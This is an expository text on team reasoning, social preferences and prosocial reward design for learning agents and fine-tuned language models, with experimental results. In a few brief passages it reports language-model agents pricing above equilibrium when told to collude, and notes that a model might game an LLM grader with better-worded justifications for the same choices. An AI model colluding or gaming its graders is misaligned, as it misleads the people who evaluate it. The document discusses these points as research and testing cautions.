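In the prisoner's dilemma they use to illustrate influence, the second player's preferences depend on the first's. Each player has one number for willingness to cooperate and another for willingness to exploit. These are 0.6 and 0.3 for the first player, and 0.3 and 0.6 for the second. The table gives the utilities after this influence, with the first player's listed first.

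| First player's choice | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.60, 0.69 | 0, 0.18 |
| Defect | 0.30, 0 | 0.10, 0.13 |

Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, even though the second player initially preferred exploitation. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The first player also preferred mutual cooperation to exploitation from the beginning, so it was never in a true prisoner's dilemma. If it had preferred exploitation, mutual cooperation would not be an equilibrium.

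Hofmeyr and Ross set Hi-Lo as the test for any account of team agency. They let the first player put a weight on (High, High) and the rest on (Low, Low). If these weights are 2/3 and 1/3 and the second player follows the first, both players get 2/3 for (High, High), 1/3 for (Low, Low) and 0 for a mismatch. This is the original game with smaller payoffs, so (Low, Low) is still an equilibrium. The framework selects High through an additional rule, Stirling's consensus choice, which picks the combination that maximises both the group's welfare and each individual's.

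Hofmeyr and Ross conclude that conditional preferences pass the test. But that result comes from the consensus rule rather than the preferences, and the rule is close to an instruction to find what is best for the group and do one's part. The individual half of the rule scores each action by adding up the group's welfare over everything the partner might do. In Hi-Lo, this ranks High above Low just as the coin-toss argument does, so it doesn't supply the missing reason for choosing High.

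Conditional preferences are more useful when an agent should adapt its goals to a partner's. They also require a lot of input from the designer. Even with two players and two actions each, the designer has to specify how the second player values all four outcomes for each of the four outcomes the first might favour. The designer also can't set up the model with circular influence between players, so at least one player needs preferences that don't depend on anyone else's.

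### What a designer has to build

A designer who only wants an agent to choose High doesn't have to decide whether the agent is "really" reasoning as a team. A program that searches for the best combination of actions and carries out its own half will choose High, and so will one that maximises a participatory utility with δ above γ. The reward alone can therefore produce this behaviour, provided it depends on the agent's own action and not just on what everyone receives. The designer still has to choose a team objective, because both programs need a ranking of outcomes for the team.

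The two programs come apart when a partner may not cooperate. In Aumann's Stag Hunt, the best total still possible is 18 for a hunter who goes after the stag and 14 for one who chases a hare. If p is the probability that the partner hunts the stag, a participatory agent does so too when

γ × (8p − 7) + 4δ > 0

With equal weights, p has to be above 3/8 for the agent to hunt the stag. But if δ is more than 1.75 times γ, the agent hunts the stag even with a partner who is certain to leave. Its material payoff is then zero each time, but its utility stays high because Vᵢ is calculated as if the partner will do what is best for the team, as in an optimistic learning rule. A designer who monitored only this utility would miss the failure, so the material payoffs need to be recorded separately.

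Bacharach's team reasoners account for the risk with ω, the chance that a partner is also a team reasoner. The designer can copy this by setting γ to 0 and replacing the best possible result with the expected result of the best plan that includes the agent's action. The agent then hunts the stag only if ω is above 3/4, as a team reasoner would.

By this point the utility function contains a team objective, a search over joint plans and an estimate of the partner's reasoning, which are the main parts of team reasoning. Combining them into one number saves little work and makes faults harder to trace. Istrate suggests that it may be important to keep an agent's regard for others explicit instead of including it in the agent's utilities. If the parts are separate, an engineer whose agent keeps hunting alone can check whether it has the wrong objective or too high an estimate of ω.

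## What experiments show about how people coordinate

An agent that reasons as a team member needs to estimate ω, the chance that its human partner does the same. Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2014), in *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*, report that more than 96 per cent of players coordinate on Hi in the Hi-Lo game. This result can't be used to estimate ω, because every leading theory of coordination predicts it. To find out how people reason, researchers need games in which different ways of reasoning lead to different choices.

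### Rival explanations

In cognitive hierarchy theory, people differ in how many steps ahead they think. Level-0 players ignore their partner and choose at random or pick whichever option stands out. Level-1 players make the best reply to level-0 players, level-2 players make the best reply to a mixture of the levels below them, and so on. If level-0 players choose at random, a level-1 player in Hi-Lo follows the coin-toss argument and chooses Hi, and players at higher levels choose Hi because they expect their partner to. The argument here describes people who underestimate their partners, not perfectly rational players. In Aumann's Stag Hunt, a level-1 player expects a payoff of 4.5 from hunting stag and 7.5 from hunting hare, so everyone above level 0 hunts hare.

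People who use strong Stackelberg reasoning choose as if their partner could foresee their move and would make the best reply to it, though they don't have to believe this. In Hi-Lo, they choose Hi because a partner who foresaw Hi would also choose it, for a payoff of 2, while a partner who foresaw Lo would choose Lo, for a payoff of 1. In the stag hunt, the same reasoning leads them to choose stag, for a payoff of 9 rather than the 7 from hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, it leads them to defect, because a partner who foresaw cooperation would exploit it. The theory makes a prediction only if the resulting choices form a Nash equilibrium.

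According to social projection theory, people expect others to act as they do. A Hi-Lo player therefore expects a payoff of 2 from Hi and 1 from Lo. In the laboratory example, a researcher expects 3 from tidying and 1 from going home, and so tidies. Philosophers and economists generally consider this reasoning irrational, since choosing to tidy doesn't make the colleague tidy.

| Way of reasoning | Hi-Lo | Aumann's Stag Hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
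|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy, level 1 and above | Hi | Hare | Defect |
| Strong Stackelberg reasoning | Hi | Stag | Defect |
| Social projection | Hi | Stag | Cooperate |
| Team reasoning | Hi | Stag | Cooperate |

The first row assumes that level-0 players choose at random. The last row assumes that the team adds up its members' payoffs and that both players are sure to reason as team members. Social projection and team reasoning are especially hard to tell apart because they make the same predictions in all three games. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) also distinguishes team reasoning from virtual bargaining, in which people do what they would have agreed on if they could have negotiated. It reviews evidence that both can influence moral decisions.

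### Games with a single equilibrium

Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, used games in which the team's best choice differed from the unique Nash equilibrium. Their 81 participants, mostly students, played five games with an unidentified partner and were paid their earnings from one game. Each game had three options, C, D and E. (E, E) was the only equilibrium, but (C, C) paid both players more. In Game 1, for example, players got £8 each if both chose C and £6 each if both chose E. A player who expected the other to choose C could get £9 by choosing D, which left the other with £5.

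A level-1 player assumes that their partner chooses at random. The last column of the table shows which option has the highest average payoff under that assumption.

| Game | Chose C (team) | Chose D | Chose E (equilibrium) | Best reply to a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 32% | 15% | D |
| 2 | 57% | 4% | 40% | E |
| 3 | 56% | 40% | 5% | C or D |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 7% | C |
| 5 | 54% | 0% | 46% | E |

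In every game, more than half of the participants chose C, although its lead over E was not statistically significant in Games 2 and 5. Game 5 is in effect a prisoner's dilemma, because E pays more than either alternative whatever the partner does. Between 76 and 88 per cent of the people who chose C expected their partner to choose it too. Given that expectation, they could have earned £1 more by choosing something else, so they weren't simply trying to maximise their own earnings.

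Colman and colleagues conclude that these players were maximising the pair's payoff through team reasoning. But concern for the partner would also explain the choice. In four of the five games, a player who expected the partner to choose C and also chose it gave up £1 to bring the partner £3, the same proportions as in the laboratory example. A weight above 1/4 on the partner's payoff would justify that, as would a β above 1/4, and the average estimate of β is 0.33. Social projection also predicts C in every game, and it would explain why people who chose C expected their partners to choose it.

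Strong Stackelberg reasoning explains the choices less well, since it never leads to C in these games. Cognitive hierarchy theory can't explain the majority's choices in Games 1, 2 and 5, but it may explain much of the minority's. In every game, the best reply to a partner who chooses at random was either the most or the second most popular choice. In Game 4, where that reply was also the team choice, the share choosing C rose to 86 per cent.

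The same people had first made choices in four everyday stories, in which each option paid set amounts to the chooser and a partner. In a story about collecting for charity, 59 per cent chose the option with the largest total, and 35 per cent chose the one that paid them most. In a story about online poker, 22 per cent chose the largest total and 59 per cent chose the most for themselves. Participants kept the money in both cases. By choosing the largest total, they gave up £1 in either story, but their partner gained £2 in the charity story and £3 in the poker story. If people gave a fixed weight to the partner's payoff, they would be at least as generous in the poker story. The reversal fits Bacharach's idea that the frame decides whether people think as "we", although people may also care more about a partner in a charitable setting without reasoning as a team.

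### Matching with a partner

Another way to test the theories is to ask people to pick the same item as a partner they can't talk to. In one version of cognitive hierarchy theory, people do this by predicting what naturally catches their partner's eye. If so, they should choose the items they would name when asked to guess what others would pick. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments, one of which strongly supported team reasoning while the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. In some games, the items people chose when trying to match differed from their guesses. Offered Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, they most often matched on Ford, the one ordinary make.

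A similar pattern appears when the options have no labels and differ only in payoff. Suppose two players each see three cards worth 10 and one worth 9, shuffled separately for each player, and earn a card's value only if both pick that same card. Players who both pick a 10 have a one in three chance of matching and earn 3.3 on average, while players who both pick the 9 always match and earn 9. Team reasoners therefore pick the 9, which was also the most common choice in the experiments of Bardsley and colleagues. A level-1 player who thinks the partner is equally likely to pick any of the four cards picks a 10, because it has an expected payoff of 2.5, compared with 2.25 for the 9.

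But this prediction depends on how the partner sees the cards. Bacharach and the economist Dale Stahl proposed a version of cognitive hierarchy theory in which level-0 players choose at random between descriptions, here "a 10" and "the 9". A level-1 player then expects a payoff of 1.7 from choosing a 10 and 4.5 from choosing the 9. This version makes the same predictions as team reasoning for every set of cards of this kind. Bardsley and Ule (2017) point out in *Focal points revisited* that two research groups observed essentially the same behaviour in a matching task with divided discs, but one counted it as evidence for team reasoning and the other as evidence for cognitive hierarchy theory.

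Team reasoners may also differ in how carefully they calculate. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden describe naive team reasoners, who ask what "we" should do but then follow a simple rule such as picking the odd one out. With five cards worth 10 and one worth 1, a pair that picks 10s at random earns 2 on average, while a pair that picks the odd one out earns 1. A careful team reasoner therefore picks a 10, and a naive one picks the 1. *Testing team reasoning* reports that in several experiments, including the one by Faillo and colleagues, only team reasoning could explain the choices in some games and only cognitive hierarchy theory could explain them in others.

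### Gintis's criticism

The economist Herbert Gintis argued in 2003 that team reasoning is not needed to explain coordination. On his account, people who have no idea what their partner will do can treat every option as equally likely (the coin-toss argument) and so choose Hi while still reasoning as individuals.

Gintis described a game that separates the two explanations. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that amount, and if they don't, each loses the larger of the two. A team should choose 10. But against a partner who chooses at random, 10 loses 8 units on average, while 2 and 3 lose only 5.2. Gintis suggested that team reasoning would fail completely here, but Bardsley and Ule knew of no evidence for this, so they ran the game with 44 people in Amsterdam. Each unit was worth 50 cents, and losses came out of a fee of 15 euros.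 Participants also played a round in which a computer picked their partner's number at random.

With a human partner, 28 of the 44 participants chose 10 and 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. When the computer picked the partner's number at random, six chose 10. More than two thirds changed their number between the two rounds, so most people evidently don't treat a human partner as a random device. The most common choice against the random number was 1, which Bardsley and Ule consider a sign that people couldn't work out the best reply. The mistake was small, since choosing 1 loses only 5 cents more on average than choosing 2 or 3.

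People might choose 10 simply because it stands out. In a second experiment with 90 people, the researchers therefore changed the winnings so that the best number for the team was 7, 8 or 5, and participants had to do some arithmetic to find it. In one version, matches on prime numbers paid their full value and all other matches paid half. The researchers expected harder problems to make people doubt their partners and play safe, but the best number for the team was still the most common choice in each version, chosen by 14 of 30, 14 of 28 and 16 of 32 people.

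In a further round, participants knew that a computer was choosing the team's best number in their partner's place. Even then, only 44 of the 90 found the right number, and 83 per cent of those 44 had already chosen it with a human partner. Most people who missed it therefore probably failed to work it out. Some participants were also cautious, since 26 of the 35 who changed their number had chosen a lower one with the human partner.

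These results are a good reply to Gintis, but they don't establish team reasoning. Strong Stackelberg reasoning and social projection also lead players to choose 10 in Gintis's game. So does ordinary self-interest, if a player expects the partner to choose either 10 or 1 and thinks the chance of 10 is above 11/31, or about 35 per cent. The expectation of 10 still needs explaining, and team reasoning offers one explanation.

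### Choosing as if the partner could foresee it

Pulford and colleagues tested strong Stackelberg reasoning in new games with three options, so random choice would match the theory a third of the time. In the first experiment, with 72 people, the theory predicted a choice in six of the games analysed. Between 78 and 89 per cent of participants made the predicted choice in four of them, but only 21 and 39 per cent did in the other two. The predicted outcome paid £3 each and gave the pair its largest total in the first four games, but paid only £1 each in the other two. Team reasoning can therefore explain the four successes and suggests why the two failures occurred. A second experiment with 127 people had similar results, with participants making the predicted choice significantly more than a third of the time in six of seven games.

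Game 1 in the table above is symmetric and separates the main theories, although Pulford and colleagues state that no symmetric game can. Team reasoning leads to C, which 53 per cent of players chose, level-1 reasoning to D (32 per cent) and strong Stackelberg reasoning to E (15 per cent). The small share for E suggests that few people were reasoning as if their partner could foresee their move. However, this is only one game, and a self-interested player who expected C would also have chosen D.

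### Friends and strangers

*Testing team reasoning* takes a more direct approach. If people reason as a team because they identify with a group, those who feel closer to their partner should choose what is best for the pair more often. None of the rival theories obviously predicts this. The researchers used sets of cards like those above and measured closeness by asking participants to pick one of seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees.

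In the first experiment, more than 600 students played online with strangers. The researchers tried to create a sense of "we" in half of them by matching partners on nationality and politics, using words such as "our", and giving each pair a shared lottery. This had no detectable effect on closeness or choices. People who felt closer to their partner did make more team choices, but the correlation was only 0.18, so closeness accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation. Participants rated their closeness after playing, so the games may have influenced the ratings.

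The experiment provides some evidence against social projection. People who had heard what they had in common with their partner saw the partner as more similar to themselves but didn't choose differently. But the difference in perceived similarity was small, so this is a weak test. The correlation between closeness and team choices fell only to 0.13 when the researchers controlled for perceived similarity.

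In the second experiment, 220 people came to a laboratory with a friend and played 20 sets of cards, either with that friend or with a stranger. Friends felt much closer than strangers (4.5 against 2.2 on the seven-point scale) but made about the same number of team choices (10.0 against 9.6). Friends matched on slightly fewer cards (4.6 against 5.2). Closeness correlated with team choices among strangers (0.25) but hardly at all among friends (0.07). Friends' choices depended more on what they thought their partner cared about, but there was no sign that they judged this correctly.

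When the researchers sorted participants by their pattern of choices, 46 per cent of strangers but only 21 per cent of friends appeared to be team reasoners. Most of the others picked the highest cards. The researchers decided on this analysis after seeing the first results, and its findings are hard to reconcile with the nearly equal number of team choices in the two groups. Still, they suggest that people who know their partner may try to predict what that person will do instead of asking what is best for both.

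### When people make the team's choice

Team reasoning has predicted behaviour best when one outcome is clearly best for the pair and easy to find, especially when the players' interests coincide, as in Gintis's game. When a player can gain by exploiting a partner, the story around the game strongly affects what players do, as the contrast between charity and poker shows. The low rate of cooperation in Charness's Stag Hunt without messages suggests that the risk of being let down also affects their choices.

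Team reasoning predicts choices less reliably when payoffs are unequal. Colman and Gold (2018), in *Team reasoning: Solving the puzzle of coordination*, review an experiment with mostly asymmetric games in which no outcome was best for everyone. Level-1 reasoning predicted choices best, especially in games with four options, although strong Stackelberg reasoning and team reasoning also seemed to play a part. Another test used four versions of the centipede game and a further version without turns. Of six theories, only team reasoning and fuzzy-trace theory could explain the choices. In fuzzy-trace theory, people act on the gist of a problem instead of its exact numbers.

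Bacharach's mathematical model has less support than the general idea of team reasoning. Colman and Gold describe two experiments in which David Butler used a wide range of games, including Stag Hunts and prisoner's dilemmas. The choices were consistent with team reasoning, but the share of team choices did not follow the values of ω that Butler had calculated from each game's payoffs. A designer therefore can't yet compute ω from payoffs and would have to estimate it from how people behave in the task.

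A rough starting estimate of ω, the share of people who team reason, is about half to two thirds. That is how many people made the team's choice in most of the games where it differed from the best reply to a random partner. The true ω may be lower, since some of them probably had other reasons. Even two thirds is below the 3/4 that a team reasoner needs to hunt the stag in Aumann's game, so an agent that adds up the players' payoffs should chase the hare when its partner is a silent stranger.

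## Training agents on a social utility

Designers of software agents traditionally assumed that a rational agent simply pursues its own goals as well as it can. In the late 1990s, Hogg and Jennings (1997), in *Socially Rational Agents*, argued that this can be a poor design for agents that share a system, and that such agents should balance their own needs against those of the system. Hogg and Jennings, in *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making*, turned the idea into a decision rule. Agent i chooses the action a with the highest value of

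Wᵢ(a) = λ × uᵢ(a) + μ × Σ u′ₖ(a)

where uᵢ(a) is what the action is worth to the agent itself, u′ₖ(a) is its estimate of what the action is worth to agent k, and the weights λ and μ set the balance.

They tried the rule in a simulated park. Six "firebosses" each guarded a region with one to three bulldozers, which they could lend to one another, and each tried to lose as little land to fire as possible. A fireboss with a fire had to decide whether to ask for another bulldozer. A loan would help put the fire out but leave the lender exposed, and asking took time even if the answer was no.

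When all six agents used the same weights, the park lost the least land with λ = μ = 1/2. This is unsurprising, since such agents maximise the same total that the researchers used to score the park. Selfish agents (μ = 0) wasted time asking for bulldozers that other agents would not lend. Selfless agents (λ = 0) never asked, so spare bulldozers stood unused. As the share of selfish agents in a mixed group rose from 25 to 75 per cent, selfless agents suffered more than balanced ones. But adding a few selfish agents to a selfless group reduced the park's losses, because they asked for the spare bulldozers.

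In *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, Hogg and Jennings (2001) let the agents adjust their weights to the number of bulldozers and the severity of the fire. This cut an agent's losses by almost half in some conditions. The agents did even better when they used past replies to learn whom to ask.

### From material payoffs to reward

The firebosses predicted the effects of each action and then applied the weights. A reinforcement learner discovers the effects by trial and error, so the designer builds the weights into its reward. After each action, the simulation returns everyone's material payoff, for example 0 to the agent and 8 to its partner. The designer's code combines these into a utility u, which the learning rule treats as the reward. With equal weights, u is (0 + 8)/2 = 4.

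If an action a has later consequences, the agent's estimate of what it is worth in state s has to include them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × (u + d × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state s′. The number d, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Larger programs replace the table of estimates with a neural network or adjust the policy directly, but they use the social utility in the same way. Many researchers call the material payoff the extrinsic reward and the added terms the intrinsic reward.

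### Two learners in the Stag Hunt

In Aumann's Stag Hunt, a selfish player needs 7/8 confidence that the partner will choose C in order to choose C too, while a player who values the average of the two payoffs needs 3/8. A learner bases its decisions on what each choice has earned so far. If its partner has chosen C in half of the rounds, a selfish learner will have earned more per round from D, but a learner rewarded with the average of the two payoffs will have earned more from C.

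More generally, let w be the weight on the partner's payoff and p the probability that the partner chooses C. Then C yields 9p + 8w(1 − p) and D yields 8(1 − w)p + 7(1 − p), so C is better when p is above 7/8 − w. Joint D remains an equilibrium for any w up to 7/8.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) analysed how the outcome of learning in such games depends on the starting point, in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. If both learners begin with enough confidence to choose C, each sees the other cooperate and becomes more confident. If both begin below their thresholds, they settle on D. If only one begins above, the result depends on the learning rule. The table applies this reasoning to Aumann's payoffs, assuming that each learner's initial confidence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

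| Learners | Certain to reach joint C | Certain to reach joint D | Depends on the learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 2% | 77% | 22% |
| One selfish, one with w = 1/2 | 8% | 33% | 59% |
| Both with w = 1/2 | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Changing one agent therefore helps, even if its partner stays selfish. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that if either agent gives its partner's payoff enough weight, joint hunting is the only equilibrium left. With Aumann's payoffs, that weight must be above 7/8. Such an agent hunts even when it expects to be alone, and its partner then learns that joining in yields 9 instead of 8. But an agent with a weight above 1/2 may also give up more than its partner gains, so they mostly recommend equal weights.

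In experiments with a simple two-player Stag Hunt, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed that the agents would hunt together. With five agents, making one prosocial greatly improved coordination when the other four played only with that agent, but had little effect when all five played with one another.

Prosocial rewards also failed in a game where the lowest effort in the group determined everyone's benefit. If all five players make the same low effort, one player who tries harder lowers their own payoff and helps nobody, so they have no reason to do so, however much weight they put on the others' payoffs.

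The researchers also trained agents in video games. In one, two agents could each pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both agents 2 points. Making just one agent prosocial helped in this game, because its partner easily learned to wait too. Doing so helped little in a game where a stag chased the nearest agent, because both agents had to step on the stag at the same moment and rarely did so by chance.

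### Penalties for being ahead and behind

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used Fehr and Schmidt's formula as a reward. They trained groups of five agents in two games where each apple was worth 1 point. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, and cleaning earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never return to an area the agents have stripped bare. In both games, an agent could pay 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

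Each penalty worked in a different game. In Cleanup, agents that disliked being ahead earned more as a group, usually with two of the five doing much of the cleaning. Cleaning quickly reduced an agent's own penalty because it produced apples for the others. Disliking being behind did not help in Cleanup but helped a great deal in Harvest, where one such agent in five was enough. That agent fined the others when they took too many apples, so they learned to take fewer, but the group lost a huge amount to fines.

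The strongest results came with an α (the penalty for being behind) of 5 and a β (the penalty for being ahead) of 0.05, whereas the average estimates for people are 0.47 and 0.33. Weights that help a group of programs learn may therefore describe people poorly, and a designer has no reason to expect that people will find an agent with an α of 5 pleasant to interact with.

*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent a target reward angle. The angle is 0° when the agent gets everything, 45° when its payoff equals the others' average, and 90° when the others get everything. The agent loses utility in proportion to the distance between the actual angle and its target. The paper calls this target a social value orientation, but it works more like Ockenfels and Bolton's relative share. An agent with a target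 of 45° loses utility from a gain by others when it is behind them and gains utility from one when it is ahead. Because the angle ignores the size of the payoffs, splits of 8/2 and 80/20 incur the same penalty.

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) cites evidence that groups whose members have different targets can cooperate more, and it treats the ability to work with unfamiliar partners as a separate problem. An agent that has learned to cooperate only with copies of itself may miss chances to cooperate with others.

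### Combining altruism and fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained agents on the constant-elasticity formula, with its weight w on the partner and its fairness exponent ρ. They replaced each payoff in the formula with the discounted total of an agent's rewards from that moment on. To handle negative numbers, the program calculates positive and negative totals separately and subtracts the second result from the first. The paper follows the format of a 2022 conference but was posted in July 2026, so its comparisons are with fairly old methods.

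The text says that agents with ρ = 0 are indifferent to inequality, but in the formula they are indifferent when ρ = 1. A designer who set ρ close to 0 to remove the preference for equality would instead get a utility close to the product form, which is zero if either agent gets nothing.

In Cleanup, the researchers used ρ = 0.2 and gave the partner's payoff a weight of 0.7. With these settings, an agent dividing 10 points would get the highest utility by keeping about 2.6 and giving its partner the rest. It values 2 for itself and 8 for its partner at 5.5, compared with 5 for an equal split. Two such agents can still end up with similar payoffs, since each is trying to help the other.

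The researchers compared their agents with selfish agents, agents that received the average payoff, and the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues. They trained pairs of agents ten times with each method, in a hard version of Cleanup where half of the attempts to clean failed. In the table, 1 means perfect equality and 0 means that one agent received everything or did all the cleaning.

| Reward | Points per 1,000-step game (both agents) | Equality of points | Equality of cleaning | Runs in which both cleaned |
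|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |
| Average payoff | 180 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Own payoff | 120 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |

In the ordinary version of the game, both agents cleaned in six of the ten runs with the combined utility and in three with inequity aversion.

The second row is the most informative. A pair that perfectly maximised its average payoff would by definition earn at least as much as any other pair. This pair earned only 180 points, which shows that the agents got stuck while learning, with one cleaning and the other gathering. The fairness term may have helped agents get out of this pattern, just as rewarding a simulated bird for new actions helped it to find worms. A designer who cares only about output should therefore treat the term as a training aid and check whether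 a better learner still needs it.

The evidence from Harvest is weaker, because all methods used a single random seed. Pairs with the combined utility earned 720 points per game, compared with 580 for the average payoff, 490 for selfish agents and 430 for inequity aversion. The other agents harvested quickly and ran out of apples, while those with the combined utility kept up a steady supply. Altruism seems to account for most of the gain. In groups of five, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference.

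Wei and colleagues searched for good values of w and ρ in each game before the comparison. They leave for future research how agents could set these values themselves. More altruism isn't always better. In Cleanup, an extremely large weight on the partner made both the points and the cleaning much less equal.

### Learning algorithms and people

Selfish algorithms can also learn to cooperate if they meet the same partner repeatedly, since each can punish the other for defecting. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared such algorithms with people in 12 versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Defecting against a cooperator paid 50, mutual defection 25 and cooperating against a defector 12. Mutual cooperation paid R, which was 32, 40 or 48, and the chance of another round ranged from 50 to 95 per cent. The algorithms used the Q rule above, with their own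 payoff as the reward. The data on people came from earlier experiments and from 240 new participants.

People cooperated more in all 12 versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Chance of another round | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 21 | 42 |
| 75% | 19 | 59 | 37 |
| 90% | 27 | 41 | 23 |
| 95% | 14 | 27 | 28 |

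The largest gap was in a version where people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and the algorithms almost never did. Algorithms that tried many more random actions during training overtook people in two of the easiest versions, by 2 and 4 points, but fell further behind in several others.

The algorithms also cooperated differently from people. People mostly copied their partner's last move or stopped cooperating after a defection. The algorithms sometimes copied too, but others repeated a choice that had gone well and changed one that had gone badly. Some cooperated only after both players had defected, so two of them playing each other alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When the researchers trained the algorithms in larger groups with changing partners, this last strategy disappeared, and it became common to stop cooperating after a defection, as people do.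 An agent that will work with many people should probably also train with many partners.

Kasberger and colleagues did not give their algorithms a social utility, but its likely effect can be worked out from the payoffs. The average payoff is R when both agents cooperate, 31 when one does and 25 when neither does. Since R is always above 31, an agent rewarded with the average does better by cooperating in every version of the game, whatever its partner does. It would therefore cooperate far more than people did in the hardest version, where they cooperated only about 8 per cent of the time. To match human behaviour, a designer would need to put less weight on the partner's payoff or add a reciprocity term.

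### Fine-tuning language models

Developers can also teach a social utility to a language model by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower task. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with worked examples. They used the utility

u = (1 − κ) × own payoff against the expected partner + κ × own payoff if the partner acted the same way

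and trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model. Here κ is a "Kantian" weight, which was 0 for the "rational" version and 1/2 for the "moral" one.

Each version learned from 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Every example set out the payoffs, the steps of the calculation and the best strategy. The examples assumed a partner who cooperated as often as people had in an earlier experiment: 33 per cent of the time when moving first, 28 per cent in response to cooperation and 11 per cent in response to defection. To help the model tell the utilities apart, most examples were ones where an altruist or an inequity-averse player would have chosen differently.

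In one example, mutual cooperation pays 81, mutual defection 38, defecting against a cooperator 90 and cooperating against a defector 34. A rational first mover expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting, so it cooperates. As second mover it always defects. If everyone followed this strategy, first movers would get 34 and second movers 90, an average of 62, whereas players who returned cooperation would get 81. The moral utility of returning cooperation is therefore 65.3, compared with 56.6 for the rational strategy.

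Both models learned much of this. In new versions of the training game, the rational model never cooperated as second mover. The moral model returned cooperation 89 per cent of the time and cooperated after a defection only 6 per cent of the time. Prompting GPT-4o to be selfish or moral had worked less well, since it still cooperated at high rates and its choices depended little on the payoffs.

Lu and colleagues then estimated the models' weights from their choices in the training game, the trust game and the ultimatum game.

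| Weight | Rational model: intended | Rational model: estimated | Moral model: intended | Moral model: estimated | GPT-4o before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (being behind) | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| β (being ahead) | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| κ (if everyone did it) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

The moral model acquired most of the intended κ, but both models kept some of GPT-4o's dislike of being ahead. Their behaviour in the two new games was also less coherent than the averages suggest. A rational player in the trust game never returns money. The rational model returned it in about a third of cases when keeping it paid 80, and more often, in about three quarters of cases, when keeping it paid 90. In an ultimatum game with an 85/15 offer, refusing left each player with 10. A rational responder takes the 15, but the rational model refused every time. The moral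 model accepted 2 per cent of these offers, although Lu and colleagues explain that a player with its utility should accept any offer.

Even in the training game, the rational model always cooperated when it moved first, including in a version where its stated expectations implied that cooperating would earn about 28 points and defecting 50. The researchers suspect that they included too many training examples in which cooperating first was correct, so the model apparently learned the usual answer as well as the calculation.

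The training nevertheless affected choices in situations very different from these games. In dilemmas about driverless cars, both models approved of sacrificing a passenger to save more people. The rational model became less willing to buy such a car when family members would be riding in it, while the moral model's answers stayed the same. When two copies of a model set prices as competing firms, under instructions that encouraged competition, the rational model charged the equilibrium price and the moral model charged less. Under instructions that encouraged collusion, both charged above the equilibrium price, but less than the original GPT-4o. Both models also became better at refusing harmful requests in a standard test.

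In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used reinforcement learning instead of worked examples. Their model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the laboratory example (4, 3, 1 and 0) and received a moral reward. One kind of reward depended on whether its actions followed a rule, as in duty-based ethics, and another depended on their consequences, as in utilitarianism. The researchers also used moral rewards to make a model unlearn a selfish strategy.

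*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had learned anything general. It criticizes the work of Lu and colleagues on similar grounds, though the car and pricing tests partly answer that criticism. The objection also applies to any social utility that a developer teaches with a single game, because a model can get a high reward by learning to cooperate whenever it sees a similar payoff table, without weighing anyone's payoff.

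The 2026 paper *Pedagogical Games* found that fine-tuning a model only on numerical games reduced its harmful actions in unrelated settings by up to 35 per cent. The reduction occurred after training on repeated public goods games but not on two-player games of reciprocity, and only when the difficulty of the games suited the model's ability. The two-player prisoner's dilemma, the usual choice, may therefore be a poor game for training behaviour that carries over to other settings.

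Training can also reward a model's reasoning. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) adds half of a moral score to the game payoff. In one version the score depends on the model's action, as in the work of Tennant and colleagues, and in the other a second language model grades the written reasoning from 0 to 4. Nobody has checked the grader against human moral judgements. A model might also raise its grade by writing better justifications for the same choices, so a tester should examine the choices separately, with new payoffs.

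### Failures and their signs

A formula that compares payoffs can go wrong when rewards arrive at different times. Suppose two agents take turns picking one apple. At every step one has 1 and the other has 0, so a step-by-step comparison finds as much inequality as if one agent picked every apple. Hughes and colleagues solve this by comparing running totals that fade:

new total = f × old total + latest reward

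If f is 0.9, the gap between two agents that take turns settles at about 0.5, while the gap between an agent that always picks and one that never picks grows to 10. If penalties stay high even though the agents finish with equal payoffs, the totals are probably fading too fast.

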